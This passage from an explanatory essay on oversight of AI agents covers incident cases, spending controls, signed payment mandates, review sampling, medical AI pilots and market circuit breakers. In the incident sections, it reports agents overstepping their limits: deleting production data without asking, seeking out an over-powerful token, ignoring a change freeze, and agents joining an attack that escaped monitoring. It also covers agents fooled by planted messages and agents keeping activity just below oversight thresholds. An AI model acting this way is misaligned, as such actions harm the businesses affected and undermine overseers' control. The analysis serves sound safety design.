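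The firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of trading, and within a year its parent company had merged with another firm. The firm also agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event. That is probably true, but the missing check is easier to identify once the fault is known. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system but didn't check whether others could send faulty orders. A firm-wide limit that blocked orders would have contained the later loss, even if no one had foreseen that the installation would miss a server.

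### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted those companies' data. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. It could also read other files on the computer, including one that contained a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full control of the company's account at Railway, the cloud provider that stored the data.

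The agent ran into a login problem and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token, found one and used it to send the command. The deletion erased the live data and the backups that PocketOS relied on.

By Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. The fault had spread through a service that many businesses shared, but had not passed to any other agent.

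Supervision consisted mainly of written rules. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced this, and nobody had to approve the deletion. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their mind, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once, so the agent had less protection against mistakes than a person using the website.

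The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to interrupt it. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company eventually recovered everything and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from software. The harm was therefore limited to the disruption and the manual work. Someone else may be able to reverse an action that looks irreversible to an agent's owner, but Crane could not have counted on that.

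Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. Both had reasons to shift the blame, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wants to keep its customers. But they agree that the token involved was far more powerful than its purpose required.

The agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken, attracted much of the attention. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted that way, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to Crane's question. The command, which appears in both accounts, is more reliable.

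Knight's software used only the access that Knight had given it, but the PocketOS agent looked for more. An owner who counts only the permissions they remember granting would therefore underestimate the exposure in Nagaraj and Lee's formula. For example, the furniture maker might give its purchasing agent a $50,000 account and forget that a file on the same computer contains the payroll login.

### Lobstar Wilde and the 52 million tokens

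In February 2026, the developer Nik Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, a social-media account and access to trading services. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply. It could now lose many times more than before, although Pash hadn't decided to give it any more money. He describes the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

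The first failure was a trivial one in which a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit and the agent's session would no longer load. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent recovered its practice of sending small gifts to people who begged online, but not the information that it already held 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320 for medical treatment, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all.

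OpenClaw, the software it ran on, normally prompts an agent to save important facts before condensing a long conversation, but the crash bypassed that step. The agent carried on confidently with its routine despite its incomplete memory, as one had at the Stockholm café.

The mistake affected only one payment. Pash had checked on the agent that day, found it behaving normally and told it to carry on. Nothing limited the size of a transfer. He learned of the mistake when people began messaging him about it, and by then nobody could reverse the payment.

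The tokens were worth about $442,000 at the market price, but Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient made only about $40,000 from the part they sold. A market price applies to small sales, and selling 5 per cent of all the tokens at once would probably have driven it down. Pash had paid nothing for most of the tokens, and he writes that the publicity brought in trading fees that helped lift the wallet above $300,000. His loss was therefore much smaller than the headline figure. If the wallet had held a company's dollars, the company would have lost the full amount.

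### A disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon responded that the interruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it.

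Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts. But according to *Financial Times* text reposted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and employees said the agent received the same permissions as its user. The engineers also hadn't required a second person's approval, though this was usual for such changes.

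Amazon attributes the outage to user error and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did so when an engineer with the same access might have looked for a less drastic repair. Amazon's remedy included requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which would help against poor decisions as well as wrong settings, whether made by a person or an agent.

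### How much weight the cases can bear

The published cases are not a random sample of what goes wrong. People report accidents that are costly, strange or funny, such as the one in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026), in which an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. An agent that ordered twice as many screws as a workshop needed would not make the news. Companies also have good reasons to keep their failures private.

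Larger collections have the same weakness. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits if customers worry about them. Even if every case is accurate, the total is a poor measure of risk without the number of agents in use. It would mean about one accident per 530 agents if 100,000 were in use, but about one per 53,000 if there were 10 million.

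The cases are even less informative about how often supervision works. If a manager stops 99 bad orders and misses the hundredth, only the hundredth can become an accident report. Accident reports can still show how safeguards fail, especially when the same weakness recurs. In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletions, but they also had enough access to delete the data anyway.

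The quality of the evidence also varies. Regulators investigating Knight and the flash crash could examine trading records and question the firms involved. For the agent accidents, the public mostly has accounts from people with money or reputations at stake. Incident databases don't solve this problem. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misread request, whereas Pash, who had the agent's logs, traced the error to a forgotten balance. Both summaries are labeled as AI-generated. A researcher who counted causes from such entries could easily get the wrong totals.

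The Lobstar Wilde, PocketOS and Amazon accidents each involved a single agent that affected no others, so they cannot be used to estimate a branching ratio. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated made contact with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its researchers, and the company learned of the breach only about a week later. It afterwards acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. One company controlled all the agents, and they were not managing money, so the incident is stronger evidence that agents can act together than that a market of them would collapse.

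None of these failures spread across society through agents that control resources. The flash crash came closest, because it passed between markets and involved many independent owners. It ended in about half an hour, partly because an exchange could halt trading. Other exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening. If agents pay each other through final blockchain transfers, there might be no institution that can halt or cancel their transactions.

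## Oversight designs for single agents

When no exchange or bank can cancel a payment, an agent's owner has to limit the damage before the money moves. The owner can restrict what the agent can do, or make it wait while a person checks. Restrictions work at any hour and any speed, but judging whether a purchase is sensible requires a person. People often judge this correctly, but no firm can afford to have them check every purchase.

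### Permissions and spending caps

Least privilege, an old principle of computer security, means giving a program only the access its task requires. The furniture maker's agent needs to read stock records and pay approved suppliers, but it doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or open the payroll file. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had worked only for managing web addresses, the agent could not have deleted the data, however badly it reasoned about the login problem.

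These limits have to be in software the agent can't change, such as the bank's payment service. Written instructions did not prevent the PocketOS and Replit deletions. An agent also needs its own login, because a person's permissions usually cover far more than one task. Employees said Amazon's Kiro received the same permissions as the engineer using it.

In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (not the commerce survey of the same name), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues sort spending rules by how much they take into account. The simplest rules list the operations an agent may use. An allowance sets the most it can spend. A programmable wallet can also apply limits based on what the agent has already done, such as its total spending in a week or number of payments in an hour.

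A running total prevents an agent from evading the approval limit by splitting a $10,000 purchase into six equal orders. If the firm also caps spending at $4,000 per supplier per week, the bank blocks the third order, and at most about $3,333 is at risk.

A harder problem is what Zhang and colleagues call "misuse under valid authorization". If the agent overpays an approved supplier but stays below the cap, every payment is valid. At $4,000 a week, the firm could lose $208,000 in a year. A cap limits how fast the agent can spend, so it protects the firm only if someone eventually checks where the money went.

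### Signed mandates

A supplier that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the customer wanted it. Existing payment systems are designed for purchases in which a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to the documentation of AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents. More than 60 firms supported AP2's launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

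The protocol relies on mandates, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The launch version had separate mandates for the user's request, the final basket and the payment. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Each can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

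Suppose the furniture maker's manager wants oak by Friday but doesn't want to approve the final order.

1. The agent drafts open mandates for up to $3,000 of oak from either of two suppliers, valid until Friday. The manager approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
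2. The agent chooses boards from one supplier, which signs the list of goods and prices.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that list. They contain a hash, a short code calculated from the list, which would no longer match if anyone changed a price.
4. The company that holds the firm's payment details compares the closed payment mandate with the manager's limits, and releases the details only if the purchase fits. The supplier makes the same comparison for the goods.
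5. The supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the manager is present, the open mandates are unnecessary, because the manager approves the final basket directly.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires the checks in step 4 to run in deterministic code, which always returns the same output for the same input. A fraudster who plants a persuasive message in a product description may fool the agent, but the message can't make this code accept $3,500.

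AP2's protection against reuse looks weaker. An agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, since otherwise it could buy $3,000 of oak from each supplier. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and AP2 doesn't trust the agent. To stop a hijacked agent from reusing a mandate, the company that holds the payment details would have to keep a record of the mandates it had already accepted.

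Mandates also can't show that a purchase was a good idea. If the agent has misread the stock records and the workshop already has plenty of oak, the order still passes every check. The manager could have noticed this in step 1, but the agent wrote the draft, and a busy manager may sign it unread. The mandates and receipts are good evidence afterwards of who agreed to what, but AP2 leaves others to decide how to settle disputes. It also doesn't yet cover agents that pass their mandates to other agents.

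### Approvals and delays

Requiring approval only above a threshold lets a manager focus on the orders that could do the most damage. If 5 per cent of the purchasing agent's 300 daily orders are above the threshold, the manager reads 15 orders in a quarter of an hour instead of 300 in five hours.

The approval is a weak check if the agent chooses who gives it, as Ash did before resetting its owner's email account. The payment service should therefore send the request to a named manager and wait for their answer. The manager also needs evidence besides the agent's summary, such as the supplier's own quote and a recent stock count.

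A delay before an action becomes final, such as Railway's 48 hours for deletions, can give people time to undo it, but only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. If an agent deletes the order archive at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday afternoon, 16 hours before the staff return. The furniture maker would need at least 64 hours, plus time for someone to read the notice and react.

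Delaying a deletion usually does little harm, because few firms urgently need to destroy data. Delaying a purchase does more harm when prices are moving quickly or a workshop has run out of screws. The firm could pay regular suppliers immediately and delay only large payments and payments to new accounts.

### Stopping an agent and keeping its records

An owner who wants to stop an agent has to cut off its access to money and data. Copies or scheduled tasks may keep running after the program is closed, and an open mandate remains usable until it expires. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves the agent time to finish its task. A firm could apply the same idea to the whole budget by letting the agent's spending authority lapse every Monday unless a manager renews it. The agent would then stop if the manager left the company and nobody took over.

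Stopping an agent can also cause harm. An agent stopped after paying for timber but before booking a lorry leaves the firm with goods it can't collect. The firm therefore needs a list of unfinished transactions and, if the agent uses a blockchain wallet, a second key to that wallet. It also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop the agent, which Knight Capital lacked.

Investigators will need records that the agent cannot change, because an agent's own notes can be false, as they were in Anthropic's shop. The bank, the supplier and the stock system should therefore write the entries themselves. The firm can make later changes detectable by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one. Anyone who alters an entry then has to recalculate every later hash to hide the change, and the last hash will no longer match the copy the firm left with its accountant.

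Such a log shows that nobody has changed an entry, but the entry may have been false from the start. The log should also record what the agent did separately from the reasons it gives. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's explanation of a decision may be plausible but untrue.

### The arithmetic of human review

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each taking 50 consequential actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to check each action. Checking each day's 500,000 actions would take a million minutes, which is about 2,080 people working eight hours without a break. Many firms would stop using the agents rather than hire that many reviewers.

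Checking a random 1 per cent takes about 21 people. If a fault keeps recurring, the chance that at least one of n occurrences is in the sample is

1 − 0.99^n

The chance of detecting the fault reaches 50 per cent at 69 occurrences and 95 per cent at 299. If reviewers recognise only six faults in ten, it takes 116 occurrences to reach 50 per cent.

How long that takes depends on how common the fault is. If one agent makes the mistake once a day, 69 occurrences take more than two months. If a bad update causes all 10,000 agents to make it once a day, 69 occurrences take about ten minutes. The reviewers would still have to look at the sampled actions immediately, because by evening the agents would have made the mistake thousands of times.

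Sampling works well for repeated, reversible mistakes. If each wrong order costs $20 to cancel, 69 of them cost $1,380, and once a reviewer finds one, the firm can search its records for the rest. Sampling doesn't work for a single irreversible action. A 1 per cent sample misses a ruinous transfer 99 times in 100, and if reviewers see the transfer only afterwards, finding it doesn't recover the money.

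The company would do better to choose which actions people review. About 0.8 per cent of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, the company's agents would take 4,000 irreversible actions a day.

| Actions that people check before they take effect | Actions a day | Reviewers | Chance of checking one particular irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | about 2,080 | 100% |
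| A random 1% | 5,000 | about 21 | 1% |
| All irreversible actions | 4,000 | about 17 | 100% |

The design in the last row depends on software recognising an irreversible action before it happens. That is fairly easy for a blockchain transfer and harder for an email that reveals a trade secret. Agents also work at night, so reviewers would have to work in shifts, or the actions would have to wait until morning.

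Reed and colleagues conclude that supervising autonomous AI after it acts becomes ineffective for managing its risks. I think they are right about irreversible actions. For the many orders that a firm can cancel or return, having people promptly read a sample is still useful and affordable.

### People as overseers

All these figures depend on reviewers paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much, even when there is evidence against it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested for it by having 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Even the most experienced group classified only 46 per cent of images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with about 82 per cent when it was right. For the least experienced group, accuracy was 20 per cent when the suggestion was wrong and 80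 per cent when it was right.

Approving orders all day is less interesting than reading mammograms, and faults are rare. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action gets through 240 in an eight-hour day. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer meets a fault about once every four days, and approving is almost always correct. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this position will rubber-stamp whatever the AI suggests. As users of Anthropic's coding agent gained experience, they increasingly let it approve its own actions, which, unlike rubber-stamping, makes the lack of review visible.

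Requiring more approvals can reduce protection because reviewers get tired. Suppose a manager notices six in ten faults when reading only the 15 large orders each day, but two in ten when reading all 300 orders. Requiring approval for every order would then cut the protection for large orders to a third of its earlier level. Using the earlier figures for the cost of checking, the smallest fault that justifies a check would also rise from about $1,330 to $4,000.

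A firm can measure how often a manager catches faulty orders by planting some among the real ones. If it plants 50 over a few months and the manager stops 30, the detection rate is about six in ten. The payment service has to block the planted orders in case the manager approves them. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

### AI systems as reviewers

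A second AI system can read every action, doesn't get tired and costs far less than 2,080 people. In the company with 10,000 agents, if one action in 1,000 is faulty, there are 500 faults a day. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80 per cent of the faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good actions. It then passes 5,395 actions a day to people, including 400 real faults, and checking them takes about 23 people. A random sample of 1 per cent of all actions would take nearly as many people to check and would contain about five faults.

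This is a strong argument for AI review, but it depends on which faults the reviewer misses. A reviewer that misses faults at random will soon catch one that recurs, but a reviewer with a blind spot for that fault will miss it every time. A reviewer built on the same foundation model as the agent is especially likely to share the agent's blind spots, as Anthropic found when its AI chief executive supervised an AI shopkeeper. Using a model from another company helps only partly, since the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues found that models from different families also accept many of the same false claims.

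People can find such a blind spot by checking a random sample of the actions that the AI reviewer let through. Suppose the 100 missed faults a day are all of one kind, such as forged notices that a supplier has changed its bank account. If ten people check 2,400 unflagged actions a day, they have about a 38 per cent chance of finding a forged notice on the first day and 62 per cent within two days. By then about 200 payments may have gone to the fraudster, so the checks prevent these losses only if the firm delays payments to new accounts.

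Giving the reviewer different information from the agent may matter more than using a different model. If the reviewer reads the same forged notice as the agent, the notice may fool both. A reviewer that sees only the payment, the supplier's registered account and the stock count reads less text that an attacker could tamper with. The firm doesn't need an AI reviewer for the simplest checks, such as whether an account number has changed.

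### Utah's trial of prescriptions by AI

An owner can start with strict checks on an AI system and relax them as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medicine. In October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. A patient answers questions and scans their face, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the pilot's stages as the company described them.

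| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every prescription afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

In the first stage, two physicians independently approve each prescription. In the last stage, a physician reviews 10 per cent of prescriptions each month. To move to the next stage, Nolla must reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state.

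Meeting these targets is weaker evidence than it seems. In the first stage, physicians can correct a bad prescription before it does any harm, so an absence of adverse events partly reflects their work. Even without their corrections, a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37 per cent chance of seriously harming none of the first 100. The figure for agreement may be too high because physicians start from the AI's proposal, which makes them prone to automation bias. A better test would have physicians write their own prescription before seeing the AI's.

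The restrictions on what the system may prescribe probably improve safety as much as the reviews do. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that any treatment not applied to the skin goes to a clinician. Most mistakes should therefore be mild and reversible, which makes it safer to review only a sample. With a 10 per cent sample, reviewers have about an even chance of catching a recurring mistake by its seventh occurrence. Fadul also said that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch.

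The state has kept some leverage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, makes Nolla responsible for monitoring and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Nolla therefore has a financial reason to keep checking after the rules allow it to check less. But the state relies partly on information from Nolla, including monthly reports on patient numbers and any outcomes the company has observed.

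An earlier Utah pilot shows that the stages can last longer than planners might expect. The company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. Its physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot on 20 April. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

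That reply is a good defence of the first stage, but it doesn't answer concerns about the later ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that results from the first five months suggest the system mostly agreed with physicians, but that the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

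The furniture maker could adopt the same scheme by approving the agent's first 100 orders, reviewing the next 500 and checking samples after that. It would have to start again whenever the foundation model changed, because the good record would belong to the old model. A clean record would also be weak evidence about the risk of fraud, since a fraudster might wait until checks were rare.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

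Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or override it, and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they should also remain aware of automation bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert named Walter said that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A company could give its overseers a stop button and a training course but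 still ask them to approve 300 orders a day, and a warning about automation bias won't keep tired reviewers alert. Testing whether overseers catch planted faults would be better evidence that the oversight is effective.

No company has to comply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The EU postponed the duty to these dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The first of these standards, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month).

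Even then, the rule will not cover most agents that only spend money. Annex III includes recruiting staff and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not buying supplies. The agent that runs the Stockholm café would probably count as high-risk when it selects staff, but not when it orders 3,000 rubber gloves.

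## Oversight designs for whole populations of agents

A thousand purchasing agents can each pass a safety test and still be dangerous together. Testing one agent measures how often it fails, but not whether the other 999 would fail on the same day because they share a model. It also doesn't show how agents will react to one another. For example, buying and selling agents can push up the price of oak even though each is acting sensibly. A furniture maker can't prevent either problem by restricting its own agent, so someone has to design or supervise the market as a whole.

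### Four layers of defence

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a market of agents. The first is the design of the market, including its gateways, fees and automatic halts. The second is a set of entry requirements for each agent, such as resistance to planted instructions and a reliable way to stop it. In the third, people and software monitor the market while it runs. In the fourth, governments and insurers impose liability, standards and premiums.

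As the paper acknowledges, several layers protect much better than one only if they fail in different circumstances. If each of the four layers independently misses 10 per cent of faults, one fault in 10,000 gets past them all. But if half of the faults that each layer misses slip past because of a weakness that all four share, about one in 20 gets through, 500 times as many. Layers that use the same foundation model to recognise fraud could easily have such a weakness.

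Many of the proposed measures are undeveloped. People have tried a few of them on agents and have used others in finance or computer security.

| Design | Where the idea comes from | Use on AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox economy with gateways | AI research | On paper, apart from sealed simulations |
| Segmentation | Computer security | Tried, with at least one serious failure |
| Limits on shared models | Financial supervision | Laboratory comparisons of models only |
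| Market-wide circuit breaker | Stock and futures exchanges | Mostly on paper |
| Register of identities | Company registers | Tried at scale, without verified owners |
| Forfeitable deposits | Finance and blockchains | Planned as part of one register |
| Compulsory insurance | Motor insurance | On paper |
| System-wide monitoring | Financial supervision | On paper |

### Sandbox economies

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be built deliberately or emerge on its own as firms adopt agents. Its permeability is the extent to which it and the ordinary economy affect each other. The researchers expect that, without intervention, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident, which in practice would mean that agents take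 part in the economy that already exists.

A completely sealed sandbox would protect outsiders, but it would be useless, because a purchasing agent has to buy real timber. The sandbox therefore needs gateways, controlled points where money and data can pass in or out. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests a separate currency for agents, which their owners could exchange for ordinary money under supervision.

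A limit on that exchange would slow the spread of a financial crisis. If a thousand agents each hold $50,000 and can convert only $2,000 a day, a fault can take at most $2 million of their $50 million out of the sandbox on the first day. But a firm that needs $10,000 of oak has to wait five days for the money. A higher limit would make the sandbox more useful and less safe, a conflict that *Distributional AGI Safety* calls the leakage problem.

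Agents can also cause harm outside the sandbox without any money leaving it. If a sawmill hires staff and cuts more oak because of the agents' inflated orders, it may go bankrupt when the orders stop. A gateway that checked only payments would miss this.

Firms may not want to enter a sandbox. If 900 furniture makers accept the delay and 100 let their agents pay suppliers directly, those 100 get their oak sooner and may win customers from the rest. The sandbox's permeability therefore depends on the choices of all the firms together, and no single firm controls it, as *Virtual Agent Economies* points out. Governments could ban dealings with unregistered agents, an option the paper mentions, but one country's ban would not bind suppliers elsewhere.

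The paper recommends small supervised trials, for example with agents that manage a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. A campus is a good place to start because its operator can require every agent to use the gateway. For the same reason, a successful trial there would provide little evidence about whether competing firms would accept a gateway.

### Segments and shared models

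An operator can also divide the sandbox into segments. In an example from *Distributional AGI Safety*, an agent in a market for running code can't directly call an agent in a market for data and has to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway. The epidemic formulas showed how such barriers limit an outbreak that starts in one place.

Barriers also block useful trade. If buying agents in one region can't see offers from another, they may pay high prices for oak while sellers elsewhere have too much. Barriers can fail, too. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that made contact with one another before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated.

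Segmentation doesn't help when the same faulty model update reaches every segment. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the remedy is to limit dependence on any single foundation model in advance, because monitoring can't remove this risk. Their chapter on cyberattacks adds another reason to do so, which is that finding a weakness in a model may take the same effort however many agents use it, while the attacker gains more as the number of agents grows.

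Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop and yields $500 from each agent. If 10,000 agents use one model, the attacker takes $5 million. If they are spread evenly over ten models, an attack that works on only one model yields $500,000, which is less than it cost to develop. This protection disappears if the same attack works on several models.

Requiring agents to use different models costs money, because some of them have to use a weaker one. Suppose the best model makes an error in 1 per cent of orders and the next best in 2 per cent. If a thousand agents each place 300 orders a day, they make a total of 3,000 errors a day when they all use the best model, and 4,500 when half of them use the next best. At $20 an error, the extra 1,500 errors cost $30,000 a day.

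In return, a bad update hits 500 firms instead of 1,000, but bad updates happen twice as often because there are two models. The rule is therefore worthwhile only if one failure at 1,000 firms does more damage than two failures at 500, for instance by bankrupting suppliers that could have survived the two smaller ones. A single firm has little reason to accept a weaker model to help prevent such large failures, since most of the benefit goes to others.

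Britain regulates the shared supplier instead of limiting its share of the market. Since 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then submit annual self-assessments and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to come under this regime by the end of 2026. The regime may make a shared model less likely to fail, but it doesn't reduce the number of firms that depend on that model.

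### A circuit breaker from trigger to restart

The circuit breaker in *Distributional AGI Safety* is tiered. It starts with mild restrictions on part of the market and pauses everything only as a last resort. With invented thresholds, a breaker for the oak market might work like this:

1. Software counts orders for oak, normally about 50 a minute. A false report of a shortage pushes the count to 150, which triggers the first tier.
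2. The market raises the fee for ordering oak and limits each agent to one oak order an hour. All other trade continues.
3. If orders or prices keep rising, the market pauses oak trading. If the trouble spreads to other materials, it pauses everything except essential orders.
4. The pause alerts investigators, who trace the false report and block its source. They also look for tasks that agents have already delegated to other agents, because these may still be running.
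5. Once the investigators have contained the cause, the market sends out a correction, and agents confirm or cancel their waiting orders. Trading resumes with low limits, which rise as long as the order count stays normal.

The paper requires investigators to classify the problem, and contain it if necessary, before full trading resumes, but it doesn't specify the details of the restart. Without something like the gradual return in step 5, every agent might submit its waiting orders in the first second and trigger the breaker again.

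The first tier has to act without a person. If the number of affected agents starts at one and doubles every minute, a breaker that reacts after three minutes stops the fault at eight agents. If someone has to confirm the alarm first and takes another five minutes, the fault reaches 256. But automatic triggers also give false alarms. A market that tests for danger every minute, with one false alarm per 10,000 tests, would halt needlessly about once a week.

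Nagaraj and Lee argue that circuit breakers, like monitoring, can't reduce the risk of an irreversible catastrophe. This result also depends on an assumption, in this case that controls applied while agents are running don't affect when irreversible actions happen. The assumption is a poor one for faults that spread, because a breaker that triggers after eight irreversible transfers may prevent hundreds more.

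### What happened when stock markets halted

American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

Traders know these thresholds, and anyone who fears being unable to sell during a halt has a reason to sell just before it. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn to the threshold. In 1994, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed with a mathematical model that traders who see a halt coming may trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

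China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on its first day and again on 7 January, when shares fell 5 per cent within a quarter of an hour of opening and reached 7 per cent a couple of minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. The rush to sell fits the magnet effect, but Chinese shares had been unstable for months, so investors had other reasons to sell. The two thresholds were also so close that prices had little room to settle between them.

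The American circuit breakers did better in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They halted trading four times in eight trading days, and the market did not go on to reach the 13 per cent threshold on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts, so this is also weak evidence.

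Regulators introduced trading halts for individual shares after the 2010 flash crash, but these halts have themselves caused problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares weren't trading. A halt confined to oak could likewise leave agents unable to price oak tables.

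AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect if many of them calculate at the same moment that a halt is near. *Distributional AGI Safety* also expects agents to learn to keep their activity just below a known threshold, and proposes hidden thresholds that change over time. These would make it harder for agents to trade ahead of a halt or stay just below the threshold. But agents could still estimate the thresholds from past halts, and a firm couldn't plan for a rule it isn't allowed to see. A halt also works only if trade can't move elsewhere. If the sandbox pauses oak trading, an agent with a bank login and an email account can order directly from a sawmill.

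### Identities and deposits

After a failure, victims need to know whose agents were responsible. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes letting an agent enter the market only if it has a cryptographic identity that is listed in a central directory and linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create.

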